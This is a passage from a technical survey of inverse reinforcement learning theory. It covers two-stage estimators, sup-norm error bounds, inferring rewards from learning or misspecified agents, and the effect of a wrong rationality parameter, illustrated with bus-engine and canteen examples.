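Modern two-stage methods keep Hotz and Miller's order but replace the tables with flexible models. They differ mainly in how they fix the function v(s), which the policy does not determine.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. Then they choose v to make the reward as small as possible in mean square, by minimising the average of

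[λ log π̂(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)]²

over the states and actions in the agent's long-run behaviour. This is a least-squares problem with a unique solution. Call the resulting reward R_LS when the observer uses the true policy, and R̂_LS when the observer uses the estimate.

The data are N consecutive decisions from one long record. Let τ be the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the agent's current situation to stop depending on where it started, and suppose that every policy in the class gives every action a probability of at least α. Then with high probability the mean squared distance between R̂_LS and R_LS is at most

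Cλ² (ln(1/α) + 2) [Δ_class + Kτ/N]

where Δ_class measures how far the best policy in the class is from the agent's, including any penalty, and K grows with the size of the class. There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because least squares is a projection and a projection can't increase distances.

But R_LS may be far from what the agent values. Minimising the average squared reward is a convention for choosing a unique answer, and there is no particular reason to expect that answer to be right. For the original two-state bus engine, R_LS gives 0.25 for keeping a sound engine (the true reward is 2), −1.45 for replacing it (true 0), −0.28 for keeping a worn one (true 1) and 0.24 for replacing it (true 0). For the manager's last decision before the company closes, R_LS predicts a 63% chance of replacing a worn engine, which is even further from the true 26.9% than the prediction with v = 0.

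The same paper shows what flexibility costs. Suppose the state consists of D continuous variables and the soft Q-function has b bounded derivatives, roughly speaking. A suitable neural-network class then achieves a mean squared error of order

(λ²Aτ/N)^(2b/(2b + D))

up to logarithms. A lower bound has the same exponent even when the observer knows v in advance. With b = 2 and one state variable, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 5.7 times as much data. With ten state variables it takes 128 times as much, compared with four times for a fixed number of weights.

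The least-squares step uses the transition probabilities and the agent's long-run distribution, neither of which the observer usually knows. Belomestny and colleagues therefore give a version that uses the recorded trajectory and a finite set of basis functions, and updates two sets of estimates at different speeds. Its error bound has additional terms for these approximations, and the term for the basis functions reintroduces a factor of γ/(1 − γ).

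### Classification, then regressions

An observer who knows the average reward in each state under some fixed weights μ(a|s) can aim for the agent's actual reward. GenPQR, the estimator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, does this in two stages. It first trains a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. Then it treats log π as a reward and estimates the Q-function of an imaginary agent who follows μ. If the known average reward is zero and λ = 1, the estimator is

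R̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q̂(s,b)

In the two-state bus problem, with replacement as the anchor with a reward of 0, the imaginary agent always replaces the engine. Its total is −19.21 starting from a sound engine and −17.90 starting from a worn one, which are the values from the anchor calculation with the sign reversed. Keeping the engine once and then always replacing it gives −17.21 and −16.90. These totals are higher by 2 and 1, the true rewards for keeping a sound engine and a worn one.

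In a large state space, the observer can estimate Q by fitted Q-evaluation, which is a series of ordinary regressions. Start with Q̂ = 0. For each recorded transition from s to s′, calculate

log π̂(a|s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q̂(s′,b)

then fit a new Q̂ that predicts these numbers from the state and action, and repeat. The transition probabilities never have to be estimated.

The guarantee bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward, weighted by the agent's own behaviour. It is at most

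√C_μ {error in Q̂ + [1 + γ√C_cov/(1 − γ)] × error in log π̂}

where both errors on the right are root-mean-square errors too. C_μ is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s), so it is large if the anchor is an action that the agent rarely takes. C_cov multiplies C_μ by two further ratios, which compare the states in the data with those that the imaginary agent would visit in the long run.

These coverage conditions can fail even in simple problems. An agent who always replaces the engine never has a worn one in the long run, but the records contain worn engines. One of the ratios is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no bound when replacement is the anchor, even though the calculation above recovered both rewards exactly. If the observer instead knew the equally weighted average reward in each state, C_cov would be 5.3, and the policy error would be multiplied by about 40. Knowing the average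 reward under the agent's own policy would reduce the multiplier to 10.

Knowledge of that last kind could come from a second dataset. One experiment in the paper combined 2,500 trajectories of behaviour, which did not include rewards, with separate records of states and outcomes, which did not include actions. The outcome records give the average reward in each state. With 20 actions and 5,000 outcome trajectories, this approach had a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action and 2.25 for its predecessor, DeepPQR. DeepPQR estimates its anchor value only from decisions in which the agent took the anchor action, so it is less accurate when there are many actions. With 40 actions, its mean squared error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

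*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* starts from the same identity but estimates summary quantities, such as the value of a proposed policy. Some of these, such as the difference in value between two policies in the same environment, don't require a normalisation because the choice of v cancels. For example, under the true rewards, always keeping a sound engine is worth 13.57 and always replacing is worth 0. With log π as the reward, the values are −5.64 and −19.21, and the difference is again 13.57.

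Plugging flexible estimates directly into such a formula tends to carry their bias into the result. The paper adds a correction that removes the first-order effect of errors in the estimated policy and transitions. Under suitable conditions, the corrected estimate has an error of order 1/√n, an approximately normal distribution and the smallest possible large-sample variance. The observer can therefore calculate a confidence interval for a quantity such as how well the agent would do after losing some of its options. This interval is more useful than a bound with unknown constants, but it covers only one summary number, not the reward of every action in every state.

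### Fitting the choices and the Bellman equation together

Two-stage methods can be unstable when the second stage repeatedly fits a regression to its own previous output. The class of Q-functions has to approximately represent every target the iteration produces, not just the final answer. GenPQR's bound includes a term for how badly the class fails this requirement. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* cites examples where such iterations diverge even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true answer.

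Its alternative is to fit one Q-function by minimising the average of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a is the anchor} × [R(s,a) + γ E V_Q(s′) − Q(s,a)]²

where π_Q(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), V_Q is the soft maximum of Q and the anchor's reward is known. The first term makes Q reproduce the choices, and the second makes it satisfy the Bellman equation for the anchor. With unlimited data, only the true Q-function minimises the sum in the states that the agent reaches. A model that merely imitates the agent needs only the first term, which is why imitation is the easier problem.

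The expectation over s′ is hard to estimate because the observer sees only one next state for each decision. Replacing the average of V_Q(s′) with its value at that state adds γ² times the variance of V_Q(s′) to the squared error. Minimising that would favour Q-functions that make the future look more predictable than it is. The method avoids this by training a second function to estimate the average, alternating between updates to this function and updates to Q.

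The loss isn't necessarily convex in the weights of Q, but the paper proves that it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means the squared slope is at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck at a flat spot away from the minimum. The optimisation error falls as T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it can take 16 times as many steps, and the statistical error falls as 1/√N. The theory assumes that the chosen class contains the true Q-function. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or beat the alternatives.

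| Estimator | Needs known transitions | Coverage | If the model class is wrong | Computation | What the guarantee measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood over soft-optimal policies | Yes | None for predicting behaviour | Bound can become infinite | Often non-convex; solves the problem for each candidate | Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions |
| Min-max | Yes, or a simulator | Every weight must affect behaviour | Converges to the closest soft-optimal behaviour | Convex for linear rewards | Relative entropy; curvature-weighted error in the weights |
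| Penalised likelihood, then least squares | Only in the exact version | Agent's record must mix; every action has a minimum probability | Adds an approximation error | Policy fit, then a projection | Behaviour-weighted average distance from R_LS |
| Classification, then regressions | No | Data must cover the normalisation policy | Adds approximation errors | Standard software; iteration can be unstable | Behaviour-weighted average reward error |
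| Joint likelihood and Bellman error | No | Agent's reachable states, including the anchor | Assumes the true Q-function is in the class | Gradient steps with proven global convergence | Error in the parameters of Q |

Min-max estimation is the most attractive option for someone with a good simulator and a short list of plausible features, because it is convex and its guarantee can lead to a bound on every reward. Without a simulator, GenPQR is the easiest to build from existing software, provided the observer knows a suitable average reward.

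### From average errors to the largest error

None of the guarantees in the table is a sup-norm bound. For linear rewards, one more step supplies it. The error in a single reward is φ(s,a)·(ŵ − w), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| ≤ √(φ(s,a)ᵀG⁻¹φ(s,a)) × ‖ŵ − w‖_G

The first factor is the length of the feature vector, measured using the inverse of the curvature. It is large when the reward depends on a combination of weights that hardly affects the agent's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the second factor, the error in the weights. The sup-norm error is at most this error multiplied by the largest feature-vector length over all states and actions.

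In the mileage example, suppose the observer applies maximum likelihood to 1,000 decisions. Under the large-sample approximation, ‖ŵ − w‖_G is below 0.077 with 95% probability.

| Mileage | Length of the feature vector | Bound on the error in the reward for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| 300,000 | 22.4 | 1.73 |

All four bounds hold at once. The length is greatest at the ends of the recorded range, so the sup-norm error over all mileages from 0 to 100,000 is below 0.44, even though the observer saw no mileage twice. By the same calculation, about 760 decisions are enough for an error of 0.5.

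The formal guarantee requires far more decisions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version of their theorem with explicit constants and no minimum sample size. For min-max estimation here, it requires about 500,000 decisions for the same accuracy, even if the observer knows the length of the true weight vector.

Giving a rarely chosen option its own weight shows the connection with p_min. In a one-step choice where that option has probability p and the observer knows the other rewards, the length is 1/√(βp(1 − p)). The typical error in the weight is 1/√(βn) in the curvature norm. Their product is 1/(β√(np(1 − p))), the usual standard error for a reward difference. Guarantees in the curvature norm avoid the larger error from rare choices only because the norm gives those choices little weight, and the larger error returns when the guarantee is converted to a reward difference. With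 a nearly deterministic agent, p is roughly exp(−βΔ), so the length grows exponentially with β.

The length is infinite if changing some combination of weights leaves behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature in a direction depends on how much the agent's actions change the future totals of the corresponding features. A feature for rain, which the manager can't affect, therefore has no curvature. The theorem still holds for the remaining weights, but no bound is possible for the reward on a rainy day. The length is also infinite if the features are flexible enough to express the free function v(s) and the observer hasn't normalised the rewards.

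The lengths can all be finite yet have no maximum. In the mileage example, the length grows in proportion to mileage, so no finite sample gives a sup-norm bound over all possible mileages. The length also grows as the observer adds features. In a one-step problem with k weights, the average squared length is exactly k/β if one measures each feature vector from its average in that state. For a neural network with no fixed list of features, this conversion gives no useful bound.

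The flexible methods therefore need a different way to convert average error into worst-case error. With finitely many states and actions, the worst-case (sup-norm) error is at most the behaviour-weighted root-mean-square error divided by the square root of the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. In the two-state bus problem, the rarest pair is keeping a worn engine, which occurs in 10.8% of months, so the worst-case error is at most about three times the root-mean-square error. If the rarest pair accounted for one decision in a million, the factor would be 1,000.

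If the states are continuous, each exact state has a share of zero, and the observer has to assume that the rewards are smooth. Suppose the error in the reward for keeping an engine changes by at most L per unit of mileage, and the density of the records in which the manager kept the engine is at least ρ throughout the range from 0 to 1. An error of η at one mileage then forces errors of at least η − Lx at a distance x, on at least one side. Provided that η is at most L, adding up their squares gives

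ε² ≥ ρη³/(3L), so η ≤ (3Lε²/ρ)^(1/3)

where ε is the root-mean-square error. The retiring manager keeps at least 73% of engines at every recorded mileage, so with L = 1 and ε = 0.1 the largest error is at most 0.35. With D state variables, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/(D + 2)). For ten variables, halving the largest error that this argument allows means reducing the average error by a factor of 64.

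## When the agent is still learning

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its own rewards. But someone who started eating at the canteen last week may not yet know how much they like the curry, so their early choices partly reflect guesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In their model, the true rewards stay fixed and only the agent's beliefs about them change.

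At lunch t, the agent has its own estimate R̃_t of the rewards, and makes a Boltzmann choice based on it:

P_t(a) ∝ exp(βR̃_t(a))

These estimates have to improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent's total sup-norm error over the first n lunches is at most f(n):

Σ_{t=1}^{n} ‖R̃_t − R‖∞ ≤ f(n)

where f(n) grows no faster than n^α for some α below 1. The agent's average error, f(n)/n, therefore shrinks towards zero. For example, if the error at lunch t is 1/(2√t), the total is at most √n. The observer still uses the frequency estimator, and needs f only to calculate the error bound.

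### The observer's error and the agent's error

As for a fixed agent, the reward error is at most 2/(βκ) times the largest frequency error, where κ is the smallest observed frequency or true probability. But the frequency error itself now has two parts. Let p̄(a) be the average of the probabilities P_1(a), …, P_n(a) with which the agent actually chose. Then

p̂(a) − p(a) = [p̂(a) − p̄(a)] + [p̄(a) − p(a)]

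The first bracket is the observer's error from seeing a limited number of choices, and the second is the agent's error from its wrong beliefs.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the observer's error, because what the agent eats today affects what it believes tomorrow. But consider a running total that goes up by 1 − P_t(a) when the agent picks dish a and down by P_t(a) when it doesn't. Whatever has happened before, the expected change at the next lunch is zero. A total with this property is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds how far it can stray:

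P(|p̂(a) − p̄(a)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

If each of the agent's reward estimates is off by at most e, each of its choice probabilities is off by at most βe/2. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant 1/2 is the smallest possible. Averaging over n lunches gives |p̄(a) − p(a)| ≤ βf(n)/(2n).

For a record of N lunches, the union bound covers all A dishes and all N points in time. With probability at least 1 − δ, from the first lunch by which the agent has tried every dish,

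‖R̂_n − R‖∞ ≤ (2/(βκ_n)) √(2 ln(2AN/δ)/n) + f(n)/(κ_n n)

where R̂_n and κ_n are the estimate and the value of κ after n lunches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the result as a bound on the sum of these errors over the whole record (their Proposition 5). When f(n) = √n, they give the observer's part of the sum as order √(N log(AN/δ)) and the agent's part as order √N. The observer's part is larger because of the logarithm.

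For the canteen with β = 1, δ = 0.05 and f(n) = √n, the bound after 1,000 lunches is 3.40 for the observer's error plus 0.35 for the agent's.

### How much of the bound is necessary

A sharper version of Azuma's inequality halves the observer's part from 3.40 to 1.70. The usual version assumes only that each step lies between −1 and 1. Here the two possible steps at any lunch are exactly 1 apart, and the sharper version uses this to restore Hoeffding's exponent, −2nε².

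The agent's part of the bound is also too large. Suppose the agent begins by underestimating how much the dishes differ, so that its estimates at lunch t are the true rewards multiplied by 1 − 1/(2√t). Its total error over n lunches is then at most √n. After 1,000 lunches, an observer who knew the average probabilities p̄ exactly would estimate the rewards as 0.97, 0 and −0.97, an error of 0.03. The bound allows an error of 0.35.

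The difference comes from dividing by κ. A small error e in the agent's beliefs changes a choice probability p by at most about 2βp(1 − p)e. This bound reaches βe/2 only when p is one half and is much smaller for a rare dish. Relative to p, the change is at most about 2β(1 − p)e, however small p is. So for small errors, 4f(n)/n could replace f(n)/(κn), which would remove the factor 1/κ from the agent's part.

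No observer can avoid the agent's error altogether. Two agents can hold the same beliefs throughout a record of N lunches while their true rewards lie on opposite sides of those beliefs, each f(N)/N away. The agents behave identically, so any estimate is wrong by at least f(N)/N for one of them at every lunch, and by at least f(N) in total. If the agent learns slowly, the observer's worst-case error therefore falls slowly too. With α = 0.9, halving the agent's average error takes about a thousand times as many lunches, compared with four times as many with α = 0.5.

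The stated order of √N treats κ as a constant, which leaves out most of the bound's size. With A dishes, κ is at most 1/A. If the canteen's agent had β = 5, salad would make up 0.0045% of its choices, so 1/κ would be at least 22,000. When the agent tries the last untried dish, at lunch n, that dish's observed frequency is 1/n, so κ is at most 1/n and the bound is of order √n.

Even if κ stays at 0.09, it takes about 75,000 lunches for the bound on the total error to fall below the total error of an observer who always guesses that every dish has a reward of zero, which is 1 per lunch. The bound on a single estimate is more useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer who wants one final answer can average all the estimates, since the error of the average is at most the average of the errors. Here the last estimate is a better choice, because its bound is about half the bound on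 the average.

The one-state setting is also odd because the agent sees the exact reward of each dish it eats, so with a good memory it would know all three rewards after trying each dish once. Learning takes longer if the rewards are noisy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to that case. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it should carry over whenever the agent's total error satisfies the assumption. An agent that averages rewards whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 would have a total error of roughly 5√n in the canteen, mostly because it seldom eats salad.

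### Learning in several states

In an MDP, the agent makes a Boltzmann choice in its current estimate of Q*, the ordinary Q-function. The assumption now applies to each state separately: over the first m visits to state s, the agent's total error in Q*(s,·) is at most f(m). The same proof then gives, for a state with m visits and with κ(s) defined within that state,

‖Q̂(s,·) − Q*(s,·)‖∞ ≤ (2/(βκ(s))) √(2 ln(2SAN/δ)/m) + f(m)/(κ(s)m)

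Abdel Sadek and colleagues multiply each state's error by √(m/n), where n is the total number of choices so far, and sum the results over states and time (Proposition 6). With f(m) = √m, the m cancels, and the total is of order S√(N log(SAN/δ)) if the κ(s) are treated as constants.

The total can be small even when some errors are large. An error in a state that accounts for 1% of visits counts for only a tenth of its size. A state adds nothing to the total until the agent has tried every action there, so if a bus manager has never replaced a worn engine, the total leaves out any error in the worn state.

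The published proof also has a gap. It applies Azuma's inequality after fixing the number of visits to a state, but that number can depend on what the agent did there. Suppose an agent in some state stays with probability one half and never returns once it leaves. If we know that it made exactly 100 visits and then left, it must have stayed on 99 of them. Azuma's inequality would bound the chance of a frequency this far from one half at about one in 80,000, but given 100 visits it is certain.

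The repair is to apply the inequality to the first m visits for every m from 1 to N, without fixing the final count, and take a union bound over m. The logarithm is unchanged, so the stated result still holds.

Averages over a random number of observations can be bounded more sharply than by a union bound over sample sizes. *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications* (2013) calls that union bound often far too pessimistic, and replaces its factor of N with one of order log N. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) gives an explicit inequality of this kind. For two states, two actions and 1,000 choices, this inequality would make the observer's margin about a fifth smaller than a union bound with the same exponent would.

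The result bounds the error in Q*, not in R. It also assumes the observer knows the sum of the Q-values in each state, which amounts to knowing the free function v(s) that choices don't reveal.

### Agents who stop trying things

Many theories of learning instead assume a no-regret agent. An agent's regret is the reward it has lost by not choosing the best option every time, and a no-regret agent's average regret per choice shrinks to zero.

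A Boltzmann agent with a fixed β keeps making mistakes even after it has learned the rewards perfectly, so it is not a no-regret agent. In the canteen with β = 1, it loses 0.425 per lunch indefinitely. The bounds above rely on these mistakes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a small reward error if the observer knows only that the agent has no regret. The proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. If it eats curry every day, it has no regret whether the rewards are 1 for curry and 0 for the other two dishes, or one third for all three. These two reward functions are two thirds apart in the sup-norm, so any estimate is wrong by at least one third for one of them. The total error grows in proportion to the number of lunches.

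The observer can still learn which dish is best by guessing at each lunch that the agent's previous choice has a reward of 1 and every other dish has a reward of 0. Acting on this guess means copying the agent one lunch late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 more in total than the agent does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for several states, claiming that an observer who copies the agent's last action in each state loses at most S more than the agent. This bound can't be true in general. If the first move leads permanently to a good or a bad part of the environment, an observer who has to guess that move before seeing the agent make it may lose reward at every later step.

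### Predicting the choice probabilities

Predicting how often a fully informed agent would choose each option is a goal between finding the best option and recovering every reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the prediction error by the KL divergence from the choice probabilities under R̂ to those under R. For no-regret agents, the example of the daily curry eater again shows that no general guarantee is possible. For Boltzmann agents who are still learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total KL error over T choices to order β√(AT), or to order β√T times a polynomial in S and A when there are several states.

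A weaker version follows from the sup-norm bound. Taylor's theorem shows that the KL error equals β²/2 times the variance of R − R̂ under some Boltzmann distribution between the two. A quantity that lies between −m and m has a variance of at most m², so

KL error ≤ (β²/2) ‖R̂ − R‖∞²

With f(n) = √n, the squared sup-norm error falls as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Once the agent has tried everything, the sum of these errors over T choices is of order (log T)²/κ². This grows far more slowly than √T, but 1/κ² is large, so in the canteen example the bound drops below √(3T) only after about 60 billion lunches. Much of the difficulty in proving the conjecture is therefore in removing κ from the bound.

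The conjecture also needs a condition on how fast the agent learns. The two agents with identical beliefs give any observer a total KL error of order β²f(T)²/T. If f(T) grows faster than T^(3/4), this error exceeds order √T, so the conjectured bound cannot hold with a single constant for all such agents.

A small KL error would imply that the observer usually identifies the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the loss from choosing the wrong option is of the same order as the total KL error, which is true only if the constant may depend on how close the best options are. Otherwise, their argument gives a loss of order √(T × total KL error), or T^(3/4) under the conjecture.

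### When the observer knows how the agent learns

The impossibility result assumes that the observer knows nothing about the agent except that its regret vanishes. An observer who also knows the agent's learning rule can do better. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues study this case in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) for the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees a noisy reward for each pick. The observer sees only the picks.

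One type of learning agent tries all the options in turn and permanently drops an option once its average reward falls behind the leader's by 2√(2 ln T/m), where m is the number of rounds so far and T is the planned total number of picks. An observer can therefore estimate how much worse an option is from when the agent drops it. With T = 10,000, an option dropped after 200 rounds is about 0.61 worse than the best, and one dropped after 800 rounds is about 0.30 worse. A similar estimator works for upper-confidence-bound agents, which always pick the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward.

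For both kinds of agent, the expected error for an option that the agent tries M times on average is of order 1/√M, up to a logarithmic factor. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that order, whatever the agent's learning rule. This makes efficient learners hard to learn from, because standard bandit agents try each inferior option only about log T times in T picks. Halving the error for such an option therefore requires going from 10,000 picks to about 10¹⁶. Agents who explore more have higher regret, but their rewards can be estimated from fewer picks.

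Knowing the agent's learning rule doesn't always help an observer infer the rewards. An agent might try options at random for the first T^(2/3) of T rounds and then stick with the one that did best. Its average regret goes to zero as T grows, but its choices contain no information about the rewards except which option did best in the random rounds.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the agent's current reward estimates rather than the true rewards, which is also the target in the observer's part of the error for a Boltzmann agent. Their agents approximate Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given what the agent has seen. For an option with estimated reward μ_a and uncertainty σ_a, the choice probability is v((μ_a − k)/σ_a), where v is a known increasing function and k makes the probabilities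 sum to 1. The uncertainty depends on how often the agent has tried the option, so an observer who knows the agent's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate it by counting the agent's choices. The observer can then invert v to find the differences between the agent's estimates.

To estimate the choice probabilities, Petriconi and colleagues let the agent update its beliefs only between batches, and apply Hoeffding's inequality within each batch. The inversion becomes unstable when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so they use only rounds in which the probabilities of the chosen option and the agent's overall favourite both reach a threshold. With four options, 20,000 picks and 95% confidence, their guarantee requires a threshold above 8.6% for batches of 2,000, and above 18.7% for batches of 500. Larger batches allow a lower threshold but slow the agent's learning.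 The error measure counts excluded rounds as zero, so it falls partly because fewer rounds qualify as the agent settles on one option.

### Learning from changes in the policy

In sequential problems, changes in an agent's policy are also evidence about its reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward function that best explains each update from one policy to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks the reward in real time from the successive estimates of agents that follow noisy gradients. Both methods require information beyond a list of choices, which must be either observed or reconstructed.

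Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, reconstruct the policies by pooling B successive trajectories, each of length T, and fitting one policy to the bundle. A larger bundle has less sampling error but mixes policies that differ more. If consecutive policies differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, their bound on the mean squared error in the first policy of the bundle is

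4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(M/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where M is the number of candidate policies. The middle term is the sampling error and the other two come from the agent's learning, so the bound splits in the same way as the one for Boltzmann agents. It concerns the policy, though, and gives no guarantee for the reward.

The bound is also very weak in the paper's own experiment, which used B = 15 and γ = 0.999. The first term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible squared error, unless ε is below about 0.00002. The method worked much better than the bound guarantees on a 7-by-7 grid. A new agent trained on the recovered reward collected an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The method recovered the rough shape of the reward from just the first 750 of 5,000 trajectories.

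### Observers who can intervene

An observer who can influence the agent can also offer it incentives and estimate its rewards from its responses, as in *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023). If someone who always eats curry switches to soup for a bonus worth 0.3 but not for one worth 0.2, they value curry between 0.2 and 0.3 more than soup. This works even if the agent never makes mistakes.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) lets a robot overrule the agent. In each round the agent suggests an option, the robot picks one, and only the agent sees the reward. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible, so the results concern regret rather than the error in the estimated rewards.

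If the agent suggests the option with the best average so far more often than it suggests any other, the robot can make the average regret go to zero by occasionally trying every option and otherwise following the most frequent suggestion. If the robot only follows the most frequent suggestion, and the agent always suggests whatever looks best so far, an unlucky early result can keep them both on a bad option forever.

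A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. When rewards are 0 or 1, an agent might repeat an option after a 1 and switch after a 0. This agent never settles on the best option when acting alone. But a robot helping it can infer the last reward exactly from each of the agent's suggestions, so the robot can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots on simulated agents over 50 rounds with four options. Some robots had the correct model of how the agent learned, while others assumed that the agent already knew the best option and made occasional random mistakes.

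| How the agent learns | Change in total reward, correct model | Change in total reward, "knows the best option" model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic estimates with Boltzmann noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

For three of the four learners, help from a robot that ignored the fact that they were learning was worse than no help. Inference also got worse. After seeing five choices by the agent in the first row, an observer with the wrong model gave the true rewards a lower probability density than it had before seeing any.

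## Testing the assumptions, and what happens when they fail

Recording more lunches makes the observed frequencies more accurate, but it doesn't make the agent follow the Boltzmann rule. Let q(a) be the probability with which the agent really chooses option a, and let p(a) be its probability under the Boltzmann rule with the agent's true rewards. Suppose the two differ by at most μ for every option. The observed frequencies approach q, so their distance from p is at most the usual sampling error plus μ. The step from frequency errors to reward errors in the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is pure algebra, so it holds whatever caused the frequency errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

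‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (2/(βκ)) [√(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) + μ]

As n grows, the square root goes to zero, but an error of up to about 2μ/(βκ) can remain for ever.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the agent breaks the assumed rule, from statistical misspecification, where the observer's class of functions is too small to contain the right answer. Under behavioural misspecification, the estimate still converges to a specific reward function, but it may not be the agent's own.

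### An agent who sometimes chooses at random

Suppose the canteen's agent follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 at 90% of lunches, and at the other 10% picks a dish at random. The observer doesn't know that some choices are random.

| Dish | Boltzmann probability | Actual probability | Estimate with unlimited data | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 66.5% | 63.2% | 0.87 | 1 |
| Soup | 24.5% | 25.4% | −0.04 | 0 |
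| Salad | 9.0% | 11.4% | −0.84 | −1 |

The sup-norm error tends to 0.16, while the bound is 0.74, since μ is 0.033 and κ is 0.090. After about 170 lunches, the standard deviation of salad's estimated reward is as small as the error from the wrong model. After 10,000 lunches, the usual 95% confidence interval for salad's reward runs from about −0.88 to −0.79 and doesn't contain the true value.

Random choices do more damage when the agent is otherwise consistent. With β = 5, the Boltzmann rule gives salad 0.0045% of lunches. If 1% of choices are random, salad's share rises to 0.34%, about 75 times as much, and the estimates tend to 0.68, −0.23 and −0.45. The largest error is 0.55, even though the agent departs from the rule a tenth as often as before.

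An observer who knew that 10% of choices were random could subtract 3.3 percentage points from each frequency and divide by 0.9. But the observer can't learn that figure from a single menu. The three frequencies sum to 1, so only two are independent, and estimating the two reward differences uses both.

### When the observer has the wrong β

If the agent's rationality parameter is β and the observer assumes β̂, the estimates converge to (β/β̂)R. An observer who assumes β̂ = 2 for the canteen's agent, whose β is 1, gets 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These estimates preserve the order of the dishes and the ratios between the gaps in their rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in sequential problems, too, a wrong β does no harm if the observer only wants to rank policies correctly.

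The scale matters when the observer weighs the inferred rewards against something else. Suppose only salad is left, and the observer could have curry delivered at a cost of 1.5, in the same units as the rewards. Curry is worth 2 more than salad, so the delivery is worthwhile. With β̂ = 2, the observer estimates the difference as 1 and doesn't order the curry. With β̂ = 0.5, the observer estimates the difference as 4 and would pay up to that much for delivery, twice the true difference.

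Choices alone can't separate an agent's rationality from its stakes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational agent playing for low stakes behaves exactly like a highly irrational one playing for high stakes. The observer needs information from outside the choices, or must fix the rationality or the stakes by convention.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of features, with the convention that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If the choices imply that the products of β and the two weights are 3 and 1, then β is 4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights are enough to compare different people's priorities, but not to determine whether curry is worth the delivery charge, because fixing their sum at 1 doesn't put them in units of money or anything else.

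*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that choice probabilities determine the scale β if the observer knows the value of every option and two options on some menu differ in value. The observer finds β by dividing the log-odds of choosing one of these options over the other by the difference in their values.

An observer can estimate β separately from the rewards by adding a payment of known value to one option. In the canteen, the log-odds of the agent choosing curry over salad are 2, which equals β times the difference in reward. Adding a payment worth 1 to the salad reduces the log-odds by β. If they fall to 1, then β is 1 and the original difference in reward is 2. At these log-odds, estimating β with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,460 choices with the payment and the same number without it. The method assumes that the agent values money linearly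 and responds to a payment as it would to an equally valuable improvement in the dish.

Researchers can also ask people to judge each option against fixed standards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models a person's valuation of an answer as normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that can both vary between answers. Comparisons between answers don't determine the zero point or scale of these numbers, but judgements against two standards do. Suppose 84% of judgements put an answer above a standard of 0 and 50% put it above a standard of 1. Then its mean and standard deviation are both 1.

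### Measuring rationality with assigned rewards

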